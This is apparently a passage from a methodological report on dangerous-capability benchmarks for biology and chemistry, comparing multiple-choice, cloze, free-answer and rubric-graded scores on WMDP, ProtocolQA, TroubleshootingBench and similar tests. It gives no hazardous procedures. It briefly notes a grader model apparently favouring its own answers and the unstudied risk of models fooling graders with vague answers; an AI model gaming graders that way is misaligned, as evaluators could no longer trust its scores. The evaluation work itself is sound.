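Removing the cued questions can't change a very high score much. Grok 4.5 scored 90.9%, or about 1,157 of the 1,273 questions. Even if it got all 405 cued questions right, it also got about 752 of the other 868 right, or 87%.

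A harsher correction replaces the chance floor in the formula for guessing with the choices-only score. If $s$ is a model's normal score and $c$ is its score from the options alone, the share of questions it really knows would be

$$k = \frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

This assumes that, when the model picks from the options alone, it does as well on the questions it doesn't know as on the whole test. Using Llama 3.3's choices-only score of 54.67% in place of Grok's own, Grok's 90.9% becomes 80%, compared with 88% after the ordinary correction for guessing. The effect is much larger in the middle of the scale. A model with OLMo 2 7B's score of 67% and a choices-only score of 50% would drop to about 35%, compared with 56% after the ordinary correction.

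The formula subtracts too much if the model used real knowledge to get answers from the options, and too little if the model's own choices-only score is higher than the one assumed. For example, the unfiltered model in the WMDP audit would get a negative estimate of its knowledge if Llama 3.3's choices-only score were used instead of its own. A developer can avoid this problem by running its own model once more with the questions deleted. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger recommended in 2024 that evaluators report choices-only results alongside the usual scores.

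## Recognising an answer compared with producing it

A model that can choose the right option without relying on luck or careless wording may still be unable to produce the answer when no options are listed. Similarly, a person who can't recall the capital of Kazakhstan may recognise Astana at once in a list of four cities.

A list of options narrows the search to four possible answers. The model only has to find one option more plausible than the other three, and doesn't have to be confident that it is true. Seeing the right answer can also confirm a fact the model has only partly learned, or let it score correctly despite a mistake. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares models' results on the same problems when they choose from options and when code computes the answer. On problems where the code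 gave a badly wrong value, the model with options often reached the same wrong value and then picked the nearest option. In the clearest cases, its output included a statement that its result was not on the list.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares three tasks: choosing the right answer from a list, verifying whether one proposed answer is right, and generating an answer. A perfect verifier could pass any multiple-choice test by checking each option, but a perfect chooser could not verify, because it relies on the guarantee that one of the options is right. If a question has only one right answer, a perfect generator could verify any proposal by producing the answer and comparing the two. For such questions, generating is therefore at least as hard as verifying, and verifying is harder than choosing. When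 a question has many right answers, generating can be easier than verifying, because a generator needs only one of them while a verifier has to judge borderline cases.

Qwen models scored much higher on MMLU-Pro and on MATH, a set of competition problems, when they were given answer options. With options, models of 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed close to saturating both benchmarks. Without options, even the 32-billion-parameter models solved only about 60%.

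### The same questions in both formats

Only a comparison on the same questions isolates the effect of the multiple-choice format. The drop in scores from LAB-Bench to its successor cannot be used for this, because the successor's questions are different and harder. Even on the same questions, removing the answer options also removes lucky guesses and cues to the right answer. If the free answers are graded fairly, the difference between the two scores is therefore an upper limit on what recognition alone contributes.

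The gap appears in several subjects. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that all twelve models tested scored significantly lower on 2,576 medical questions when the answer options were removed. GPT-5.6 Luna remained the best at free answers, but its score also fell sharply. In the environmental-science comparison, a gap remained even after the multiple-choice scores were corrected for guessing and any computed answer within 20% of the right value was accepted.

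Stronger models seem to lose less when the answer options are removed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on news questions and found that options raised the average score by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and by 21 points for GPT-4o mini. These figures use the highest of three graders' scores for the free answers, so a stricter grader would have found larger gaps. The gap also varied by language and reached 32 points for GPT-5 in Arabic. In the medical results, too, options made the smaller models look closer to the larger ones than they were. A gap measured on small models may therefore overstate the gap for a leading model, which matters for the next experiment.

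### Scoring each option separately

O'Brien and colleagues audited WMDP biology for cues and also tested models on it without showing the options together. In this method, called cloze scoring, they ran the model four times on each question, once for each option, and recorded the probability the model assigned to that option as the answer. They adjusted for length, so that options didn't score lower just for being longer, and counted the most probable option as the model's choice.

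Some questions make no sense without the full list of answer options, such as those that ask which is worst or that include "Both A and C". O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to find these and removed 197, leaving 1,076 questions.

| Model | All 1,273 questions, options shown | 1,076 questions, cloze | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 46.28% | 26.15 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.60% | 49.81% | 19.79 |
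| OLMo 2 7B | 67.32% | 42.94% | 24.38 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 66.38% | 45.35% | 21.03 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.86% | 38.10% | 25.76 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.04% | 36.15% | 24.89 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.79% | 36.34% | 16.45 |

The two columns don't cover exactly the same questions, but this can't explain most of the fall. Llama 3.1 answered about 922 of the 1,273 questions correctly with options. Even if it got all 197 of the removed questions right, it still got about 725 of the remaining 1,076 right, or 67.4%. Its score on those remaining questions therefore fell by at least 21 points.

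Cloze scoring still doesn't test free recall, because the model never writes an answer. The program scores four options, one of which is always right, so random guessing would still get 25% on average. After the standard correction for guessing, Llama scores 28% with cloze scoring and 63% with ordinary scoring. The unfiltered model scores 15% and 37%.

These low figures probably exaggerate how little the models know. Cloze scoring depends on the exact words of each option, so a model may give the right answer a low probability because it would have worded it differently. The model also has no chance to reason before answering. Chandak and colleagues compared cloze scoring with free answers to MATH problems, which a program can grade reliably, and found almost no relation between the two. Ordinary multiple choice matched the free answers better, but still not well. Maths is an extreme case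 because models usually need to work towards the answer, and cloze scoring may suit factual biology questions better.

The filtered models give some reason to take the cloze results seriously. O'Brien and colleagues found that these models scored about chance on the cloze test but above chance on multiple choice, even on the questions without obvious cues. Some of that above-chance performance may have been skill at handling options. The team suspected the same after they altered the filtered models' internal states to push them towards right answers, which raised the multiple-choice scores but not the cloze scores.

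All seven models have only 4 to 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than the models whose scores now matter for risk assessments. The format also affects some of them more than others. Llama scored nearly three points higher than Tulu with answer options and three and a half points lower without them.

### Comparing free answers with a reference

Free answers are harder to grade because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and paying experts to read thousands of them is slow and expensive. Chandak and colleagues propose a method called answer matching. The model being tested sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model then receives the question, that answer and the option originally marked correct (the reference), and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. To match, the free answer must contain everything in the reference, though it may add detail,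 and any number must be within 1% of the reference value.

The second model only has to recognise a paraphrase or a change of units. This requires no knowledge of the subject and is easier than judging an answer without a reference.

To check the method on questions with worded answers, two of the researchers graded 800 free answers to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA Diamond, the part of GPQA with the most reliable answer key. The answers came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B. The two graders kept only the questions that they both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single right answer. That left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 of the 198 in GPQA Diamond.

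They measured agreement with Scott's $\pi$, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \bar{p}^{\,2} + (1-\bar{p})^2.$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and $\bar{p}$ is the average share they mark as correct. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The adjustment matters because a grader that marked every answer correct would agree with the truth 70% of the time for a model with 70% accuracy, but its $\pi$ would be slightly below zero.

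On both tests, recent models agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Multiple-choice results agreed much less. The MATH problems, where the truth doesn't depend on a human grader, gave these figures for the answers of one 7-billion-parameter model:

| Way of grading | Agreement with the true result ($\pi$) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
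| Answer matching by a model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice result disagreed with the true result, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer.

The fourth row is relevant to the Virology Capabilities Test, whose multiple-response questions also require a model to judge every statement. On MATH, this method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods agreed only moderately on which questions the model could solve. If the same holds for virology, which should not be assumed, a multiple-response test could give a fair overall score but be unreliable about particular skills.

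Removing the answer options lowered scores on GPQA Diamond by more than 20%, and the best model tested scored about 60%. It also changed how the models ranked. Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama trained on another model's outputs dropped considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, and Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft's WizardLM dropped in the GPQA Diamond ranking. Several commercial models, including versions of GPT, moved up, perhaps because their developers optimise them for conversation.

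The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may show a smaller gap. The selection of questions also limits the result, because it removed more than half of them and those left were more often from science and engineering, with one definite answer. In practical biology, a question about what to do next often has several good answers. A right answer missing from the key would count as wrong, making the free score too low and the gap too large, though listing several acceptable answers can reduce this problem. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could fool the grader by giving vague answers or several at once, which would make the free score too high.

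### Choosing biological software

The research organisation RAND used both formats in a test closer to biological risk. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could name suitable software for biological design tasks. Using such software usually takes expertise, so a model that can select and run it could remove an obstacle for a beginner.

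The test has 61 questions. Thirty-two ask which program performs a function, such as generating protein structures, without giving a purpose. The other 29 describe a design goal that carries some risk. The researchers wrote the two sets separately, so the second set is not the first with context added.

Every question came in both formats. The model either chose from a list of 53 programs, identified only by name, or had to name a program itself. Seven models answered everything three times, for 366 attempts per model: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. All could search the web and open pages in both formats.

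On the function questions, six of the seven models scored above 80% when given answer options. Every model scored higher with options than without, but only marginally, and many were at or near 80% in both formats. Open-weight models did about as well as closed ones. Scores were lower on the scenario questions, and the models again generally did better with options.

Several features of the test could explain why the gap is so small compared with the 20 points or more on WMDP and GPQA Diamond. With 53 options, a blind guess is right only about 2% of the time if one program is acceptable, and somewhat more often if several are. The options were names without descriptions, so a model could not use an option's length or phrasing as a cue and still had to know or find out what each program does.

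Web search probably narrowed the gap further. A model that searches for software with a certain function will find pages that mention candidates and can choose among them, so the free format also became partly a test of recognition. This is realistic, since a person using a chatbot may have search switched on, but the result is weak evidence of what the models could recall unaided.

The two formats also had different standards for a right answer. With options, a model earned the point for choosing any listed program that the researchers had marked as suitable. Without options, it could also name an unlisted program, as long as that program was suitable and specific enough. All 53 listed programs used AI, but an unlisted one didn't have to. The researchers judged unlisted answers by reviewing the literature. Accepting them was fair because the list was never meant to be complete, but it made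 the questions without options easier in one respect, which would hide part of any advantage from seeing the options. If only listed programs had counted, the gap between the formats would have been at least as large and perhaps much larger.

Thirty-two questions are also too few to measure a small gap. At a score of 80%, the standard error is about seven points, so a single model's difference of a few points could easily be chance. All seven models did better with options, which makes a real advantage more likely, but they answered the same questions and may have got the same ones wrong. The result suggests that the advantage of options can be small when the answer is a name, search is available and the grader accepts alternatives. It doesn't apply to questions that need an explanation or a diagnosis.

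Lee and colleagues say the scenario questions measure the marginal uplift a model may provide in choosing software. But the study had no human participants and made no comparison with someone using the same search engine alone. The scores show that models can name suitable software, but not how much longer a beginner would take without a model.

### Refusals that look like ignorance

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal earns no points on a free-answer test. Researchers who compare free-answer scores with multiple-choice scores can therefore mistake a refusal for a failure to recall the answer.

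Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, measured how often this happens on WMDP. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B every question in multiple-choice form and, repeatedly, in free-answer form. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version of a question, even when they often refused the free-answer version. They also chose the right option about as often on these questions as on those they never refused, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the refusals.

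Llama refused about 10% of all free-answer attempts and Qwen about 1%. A free-answer version of WMDP that counted refusals as wrong would therefore lower Llama's score by roughly a tenth and barely change Qwen's, even if the two models knew the same things. The researchers did not grade the free answers for correctness, so their results show the size of this confound but not of the recognition gap. They also identified refusals by typical phrases, which would miss deliberately vague answers.

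Both models are small, and leading models can behave differently. In the RAND test, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused some questions in both formats, even function questions. Lee and colleagues also count blocks by an external content filter as refusals, which may explain some of the contrast. Refusals lowered Opus 4.7's overall score relative to the other models, and were much more common on the scenario questions, especially among closed models. Models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse on the scenario questions, so refusals were only part of the reason for the lower scores.

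If a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions and answers a share $p$ of the rest correctly, its free-answer score is

$$s = (1-r)\,p.$$

Suppose a model scores 80% with answer options and 60% without them, and that it refuses 20% of the questions without options, with refusals counted as wrong. It then gets 75% of the questions it attempts without options right. The format could account for the full 20-point gap if the model knew none of the refused answers, or for none of it if the model knew them all. We can't distinguish these cases from the scores alone.

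The cleanest way to keep refusals from affecting a free-answer test is to use a version of the model without refusal training or filters. A developer can switch off the safeguards for the test, just as xAI switched them off for Grok's WMDP runs. Refusals can't explain the fall in cloze scores for the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained themselves, because those models never went through a separate stage of instruction training and cloze scoring doesn't ask a model to write anything.

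Outside evaluators usually can't get such a version of a closed model. They can report refusals as a separate category, as Lee and colleagues did, and compare the formats on questions that the model answered in both. That comparison is also biased, because the model is likely to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and the remaining questions are the least useful for measuring the knowledge that the test was meant to find.

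## Answering questions about protocols compared with repairing and writing them

Naming a suitable program takes one right answer, while a laboratory protocol takes dozens that have to fit together. A bread recipe also depends on several details being right. Someone can know that yeast makes dough rise and that bread needs a hot oven, and still bake a dense loaf because the recipe omits the second rise, gives the salt in the wrong unit or adds boiling water to the yeast.

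A question about one ingredient tests almost none of what it takes to write or repair a protocol such as a bread recipe. The writer has to put the steps in the right order and keep the quantities matched, so doubling the flour means doubling the water too. The recipe also has to include things that experienced bakers do without thinking. When the loaf comes out flat, the baker has to work out which step caused the problem and fix it without upsetting a later one.

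### How errors add up

If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 90% to 95%, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting a 20-step procedure right rises from 12% ($0.9^{20}$) to 36% ($0.95^{20}$). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly notes that errors compound in biological experiments, so one step with a low success rate can limit a whole project's chance of success.

Real mistakes aren't independent, so the same 95% accuracy per step can produce very different results. If a model gets the whole experiment wrong 5% of the time and makes no mistakes otherwise, 95% of its procedures are flawless. If it makes exactly one mistake in every 20-step procedure, at a random step, each step is still right 95% of the time but no procedure is flawless. Both models would get the same score on single questions. Steps also depend on one another. A volume chosen early fixes the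 concentration needed later, so one bad choice can spoil steps that look reasonable on their own.

Not every mistake ruins the procedure, though, and people can repeat a step that failed. Suppose a laboratory worker notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the whole procedure succeeds 95% of the time, up from 36%. Noticing and diagnosing failures can therefore matter more than writing a perfect plan at the start.

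OpenAI hypothesises in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main bottlenecks for novices trying to create known biological threats. This may be why so many of the tests are about troubleshooting.

### ProtocolQA with and without options

If ProtocolQA had a question about a loaf ruined by boiling water, one of the options would be to let the water cool. Without the options, the solver would have to work out that the water might be the problem.

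OpenAI turned 108 of the ProtocolQA questions into short-answer questions about how to fix errors in protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes these errors as "egregious", but 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience had a median score of 42%. Every model compared in August 2025 scored lower, including the best of them, OpenAI's o3.

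Newer models have roughly caught up with the median scientist. OpenAI reports 43.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 41.4%, or 45.4% counting refusals as correct. The standard error on 108 questions is nearly five points, so these scores don't show that either model is better than the other or the median scientist. For comparison, OpenAI reports an ordinary accuracy of 84.8% on 400 WMDP questions in an experiment with the same two models.

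OpenAI's threshold for ProtocolQA is 54%, which it described as the "consensus" expert baseline in its 2025 card but as the 80th-percentile expert's score in both 2026 cards. The two measures can differ widely. On another of OpenAI's tests, the consensus baseline, which treats the experts' most common response to each question as their joint answer, was 80%, while the 80th-percentile expert scored 63%. If 54% is a consensus score, a model just below it could still outscore most individual scientists.

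Other developers report much higher free-answer scores. xAI reported 87.0% for Grok 4.5, about twice what OpenAI's models achieved. Grok is unlikely to be twice as good at repairing protocols, because when a team at Benchling, a laboratory software company, gave Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same protocol tasks, Grok scored 38.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.1%.

A more likely explanation is that the companies ran or graded ProtocolQA differently. One company may have accepted any sensible fix, while the other accepted only the fix in the answer key. Web access could also matter, because a model that finds the original protocol online can compare the two versions and spot the altered step. When OpenAI tested models with browsing in 2025, it blocked a list of websites and checked the browsing records for cheating. A free-answer score on ProtocolQA is hard to interpret without knowing the grading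 and browsing rules.

Because OpenAI kept the original questions, its version could be used to measure how removing the answer options affects scores. That would require scores for the same model in both formats, with the same browsing rules, but OpenAI's cards give only the free-answer scores. Those scores show that models find these repairs hard, but they can't be used to determine how many points the options would have added.

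Laurent and colleagues also changed the questions in ProtocolQA2, the successor to ProtocolQA in LABBench2. Its 125 tasks use longer and more complex protocols, some unpublished. An expert introduced an error into each protocol, such as a changed incubation temperature, that would cause an unambiguous bad result. The model is given this result and must name the error that caused it. In some tasks, it must read the protocol as a PDF.

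Models are prompted to name only one error because they tend to suggest several changes at once. This makes the test stricter than it would be if any list containing the right fix earned credit. It may also make the test less realistic, since a scientist with a failed experiment might welcome several possible causes to check.

Scores on the protocol tasks fell from LAB-Bench to LABBench2, as scores generally did, but the longer protocols could account for some of the drop. Laurent and colleagues give no expert baseline for the new tasks, so experts might have lost just as many points.

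Two other public tests, BioLP-bench and BioProBench, use related tasks. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes BioLP-bench as a test in which each protocol contains a critical mistake and the model must identify the step responsible. BioProBench covers both correcting errors and generating protocols. Meta lists BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA among its tests of "experimental design", but neither requires a model to design an experiment. Both test repair in an unusually simple form, because the model knows that the text contains a serious error. When an experiment fails in a real laboratory, the protocol may be correct and the cause may be a spoiled reagent or a handling mistake.

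### Repairing unpublished protocols

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to stop models from relying on protocols they had seen in training or could look up. Scientists with PhDs in fields such as virology and genetics wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves. Anyone who started from a published protocol had to significantly change at least several steps. For each protocol, the scientists wrote three questions in which someone makes a subtle or realistic mistake, such as poor technique when breaking up a sample, and gets a bad result. Other experts reviewed the questions. The model has to say in a short answer what went wrong and how to fix it.

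Twelve other scientists with PhDs took the test, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. In August 2025 every model OpenAI tested scored below this, with o3 again the best. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 48.0%. Free-answer scores can therefore rise quickly too, and memorised protocols probably don't explain this increase.

OpenAI ran four tests of practical biology on GPT-6 Astra, two with answer options and two without. The table includes an estimate of how often Astra was right when it answered. The estimate assumes that refusals account for the whole difference between OpenAI's two scores.

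| Test | Format | Score | Score if refusals count as right | Estimated accuracy when it answered | OpenAI's expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | One of four options | 63.3% | 90.0% | 86% | 80% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | All true statements | 55.8% | 63.1% | 60% | 31% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Free answer | 48.4% | 63.5% | 57% | 36.4% |
| ProtocolQA | Free answer | 41.4% | 45.4% | 43% | 54% |

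Astra did best by far on the four-option test and worst on a free-answer test. The questions differ from row to row, so the format is only one possible reason. Still, a reader could conclude that Astra troubleshoots better or worse than a panel of experts, depending on whether they saw only the first row or only the last.

Astra's refusals also complicate the comparison between formats. Epifantsev and colleagues found that two small models almost never refused multiple-choice questions, but Astra seems to have refused about 16 of the 60 four-option questions. OpenAI attributes these refusals mostly to safety training. OpenAI's adjusted score counts every refusal as a success, so it is a deliberate upper limit rather than an estimate of what Astra knows.

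Scores on TroubleshootingBench seem to have levelled off. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than its predecessor GPT-5.5, and Astra scored about the same as Sol. OpenAI suspects that the test is close to saturation, even though the best models still miss about half the questions. Scores can stop rising well short of 100% if many questions have more than one defensible answer.

The low expert scores fit this explanation. About four in five scientists matched the answer key on at most 36.4% of the questions, although other experts had reviewed the questions. Some may have been working outside their own field. Others may have proposed fixes that would have worked but weren't in the key. If they did, a model could beat the experts partly by guessing better which of several reasonable fixes the question writer had in mind. OpenAI doesn't break down the missed questions in a way that would show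 whether this happened.

A model that can explain a procedure well may still be unable to find a fault in one. In 2025 OpenAI also gave models long free-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and another model graded the answers against a detailed rubric (a list of points that a good answer should contain). OpenAI concluded that all the models in that comparison seemed able to gather relevant information on every stage. On both troubleshooting tests, however, all the models fell short of the expert baselines. Removing the answer options is therefore not enough to make a test hard, because a model can write fluently about a procedure from general knowledge without being able to find the specific error in a faulty one.

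### Adapting a protocol to a new experiment

Scientists rarely follow a published protocol exactly, because they may have a different cell type, a smaller sample or no access to one of the instruments. Changing one step can require changes to later steps. BenchBench-Protocol tests whether a model can make such changes.

Sivakumar and colleagues compared published protocols with versions that scientists had modified on Benchling's platform for their own experiments. They used the differences to write 149 tasks based on 96 protocols in nine areas of biology. The tasks mostly cover everyday work such as purifying proteins, growing cells and staining samples. At least two scientists with PhDs reviewed each task. The model receives a scientist's question and the published protocol, can search the web, and writes one free-form answer.

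A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, grades the answer one criterion at a time. It awards 0, 1 or 2 points for each criterion, where 1 is partial credit. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$ and the answer earns $g_j$ points on it, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j}{2\sum_j w_j}.$$

If a rubric has three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, an answer that earns full credit on the first, half credit on the second and none on the third scores 13 out of 20, or 65%.

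Each of nine models answered every task ten times. The table shows the average score for a single answer and the expected score for the best of ten answers.

| Model | One answer | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 52.7% |
| Inkling | 39.4% | 54.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 53.3% |
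| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 47.6% |

The best-of-ten figures apply only if the user can tell which answer is best. An experienced scientist might be able to do this to some extent, but a novice who could do it reliably would hardly need the model. The single-answer column is therefore probably the better guide for novices.

Some of the low scores reflect refusals and badly formatted output, both of which earned zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7% of the requests, and GLM 5.2 returned badly formatted output 12% of the time. If GLM had done as well on those attempts as on the rest, it would have scored about 42%, slightly above GPT-5.6 Luna. Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models never refused, so they lost points because of their answers.

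In an informal review of the models' errors, Sivakumar and colleagues found that the area of biology mattered less than the type of task. Some models were better overall, but none had a distinctive speciality. The models did relatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental results, but worse when a task depended on tacit knowledge or on judging which explanation was most likely or which approach was best. This may be why they had more trouble with troubleshooting and adapting procedures. This weakness limits uplift because a novice can't supply the missing judgement either.

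Several features of the test could make the models look worse than they would be in use. Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult tasks, so the models probably do better on routine changes. The model gets one message and can't ask which reagents or instruments the scientist has. In 23 of the tasks, the main point is what to record for later, such as batch numbers and changes to the plan, which matters for science but isn't necessary for an experiment to work.

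No human experts took the test, so a score of 59% could be well below what a competent scientist would earn, or above it. Experts scored low on TroubleshootingBench, so they might not get close to 100% on this test either.

### What a rubric can miss

A rubric adds up points, but the steps of a procedure depend on one another, so the score does not measure how often the procedure would work. A procedure that earns 59% of the available points will never work if it omits a step needed to keep the cells alive, but it may work every time if it lacks only details about record-keeping.

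A rubric with only positive points can also reward text that would fail in the lab. The grader in BenchBench-Protocol checks for particular points, so a serious mistake that the rubric's writers didn't anticipate may not lower the score. The grader has no web search or tools, so it can't look up a doubtful quantity. Longer answers also have an advantage, because they are more likely to mention something on the rubric.

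OpenAI's results on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that also uses rubrics, show how much answer length can affect scores. GPT-5.1 scored 64.2% with answers averaging 4,222 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6% with answers averaging 1,764. OpenAI adjusts for length by deducting about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points for shorter answers. This adjustment puts Sol ahead, 57.0% to 50.9%. The scoring formula for BenchBench-Protocol does not adjust for length. It is unclear how much this matters, since it may be harder to earn points on a protocol by writing more.

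Grading can also make the opposite error and penalise a valid alternative. The rubrics in BenchBench-Protocol come from what one scientist actually did, which may have depended on the materials available that week. Another scientist could have solved the problem differently. Reviewers checked that the rubrics were scientifically accurate, but an accurate rubric can still omit valid solutions. Sivakumar and colleagues also don't report whether the modified protocols worked, so even a perfect score shows only agreement with a scientist's decision, not that the experiment would succeed.

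Scores also seem to depend on how strict the grader is. Sivakumar and colleagues say they saw no significant difference between two graders, but the results in their appendix suggest there was one. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks, it gave scores 5.7 points higher on average than GPT-5.6 Terra had, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.8 to 7.8 points. It raised the score for its own answers by 10.6 points, more than it raised any other model's. It may favour its own writing, or its answers may have contained more points on the border between partial and full credit. The ranking hardly changed, and Opus 5 came first with either grader.

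Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *K-Bench*. They ran 178 real user requests from their company's scientific AI service through nine models, and had three other models judge the results without knowing which model had produced them. The judges agreed fairly well on the ranking, though not on which model came first. They disagreed more about the absolute scores. Depending on the judge, zero, one or two models reached 8 out of 10, the score meant to indicate work that a scientist would accept with minor edits.

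Anyone using such a score to decide whether a model is dangerous needs its absolute level, not the model's ranking. An expert baseline helps because a harsh grader will lower the experts' scores too. TroubleshootingBench has an expert baseline, unlike BenchBench-Protocol, so its results better show how a model compares with a scientist, although its questions come from fewer protocols.

All nine models in K-Bench scored lower for scientific accuracy than for communication, by an average of 1.1 points out of 10. The judges also flagged overclaiming in 31% of their assessments, more than any other fault. The requests came from many sciences, and probably few were about protocols. The finding is still relevant to who can use a model's help, because an expert can correct a well-written answer with weaker science more easily than a beginner can doubt it.

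### Designs that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can test the procedure itself instead of comparing its wording with a list. Laurent and colleagues did this for molecular cloning, in which scientists join pieces of DNA and let bacteria copy the result. Models now score above the human level on the older LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions about cloning projects, although Laurent and colleagues caution that the human results had weaknesses.

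In the new version the model has to design the whole project, which includes choosing or designing the DNA and the enzymes and writing every step in a simple formal language. A program then checks the parts and simulates the procedure from beginning to end. This avoids both of the main problems with rubrics, because any design that works in the simulation passes, even if no expert thought of it, and a well-written design that produces the wrong DNA fails.

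Web search and code execution raised the models' scores considerably and narrowed the gaps between them. The main difficulty was precision, because the DNA sequences are often 3,000 letters or longer and a model can understand the operation perfectly but copy a sequence wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to do better when they received the sequences as files rather than pasted into the prompt. Models did very poorly when they had to find the sequences in databases themselves.

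Models showed similar weaknesses on a separate set of 400 shorter tasks about DNA and proteins. They did better on calculations over a whole sequence, and all did worst when they had to pick out or alter a particular stretch of a longer one, as in designing primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts. Ordinary laboratory software already prevents these mistakes, and Laurent and colleagues suggest giving models access to it. A low score here may therefore reflect a lack of tools more than a lack of understanding, and could rise quickly.

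There are only 14 cloning designs, so each one changes the score by about seven percentage points. At a score of 50%, the standard error would be about 13 points. Fourteen designs are enough to show that producing a complete design is a different task from answering a multiple-choice question about one, but too few to rank models with similar scores.

Simulated results also depend on the accuracy of the simulation. OpenAI is retiring a test in which models design DNA for certain proteins to bind to, because another model predicts the binding strength and nobody checks the predictions in a laboratory. OpenAI expects it to become harder to tell real progress from a model's copying of the predictor's mistakes. Cloning follows better-understood rules, so a simulation of it is more trustworthy, but the simulated scientist never makes handling errors such as pipetting the wrong volume or leaving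 the enzyme out of the freezer overnight.

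## Multiple-choice and free-answer results in chemistry

The main public test of hazardous chemistry is the chemistry part of WMDP, which has 408 four-option questions. Reflection lists the topics as general chemical knowledge, synthesis, procurement, purification, analysis, deployment, bypass mechanisms and miscellaneous. The table shows results from 2026. The third column estimates how many questions each model answered correctly without guessing, assuming that it guessed blindly on the rest.

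| Model | WMDP chemistry | Corrected for guessing | Points below its WMDP biology score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 87.3% | 83% | 3.6 | xAI |
| GLM-5.3 | 78.2% | 71% | – | Reflection |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.5% | 69% | 9.9 | Meta |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.3% | 64% | 13.0 | Meta |
| Qwen3-Coder | 65.9% | 55% | 17.3 | Meta |
| Code World Model | 64.6% | 53% | 13.5 | Meta |
| Beam | 62.4% | 50% | – | Reflection |

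Every model with a score on both parts did worse in chemistry. This may partly reflect a general weakness, since *ChemInsight* (2026) notes that language models are considerably weaker in chemistry than in subjects such as history or programming. The chemistry questions could also be harder, or their options could give away the answer less often. O'Brien and colleagues checked only the biology questions for such cues, and nobody seems to have done the same for chemistry. Refusals explain very little of the difference, since gpt-oss-120b refused 1.7% of the chemistry questions, or about seven, and the other three models Meta tested refused none.

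Most of these scores fall in the middle of the scale, where lucky guesses and cues in the options matter most. They are also less precise than the biology scores, because chemistry has a third as many questions. Meta gives margins of error of four to five points, about double those for biology. Llama 4 Maverick's lead over gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder's lead over Code World Model could therefore be due to chance.

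Reflection warns that higher accuracy on a forced-choice test "does not, by itself, demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability." It adds that WMDP chemistry doesn't show whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation or could use its knowledge in a multi-step task.

Reassuring conclusions need similar caution. Reflection concluded, from this test and outside evaluations, that Beam's chemical knowledge remains at the level of general, publicly available science. WMDP can't establish this, because its writers left out anything too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues argued that a low score is reassuring, but 62.4% isn't low in the sense they meant. It suggests that Beam knew about half the answers, even though Reflection gave it no chance to reason first.

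### Questions that refer to their options

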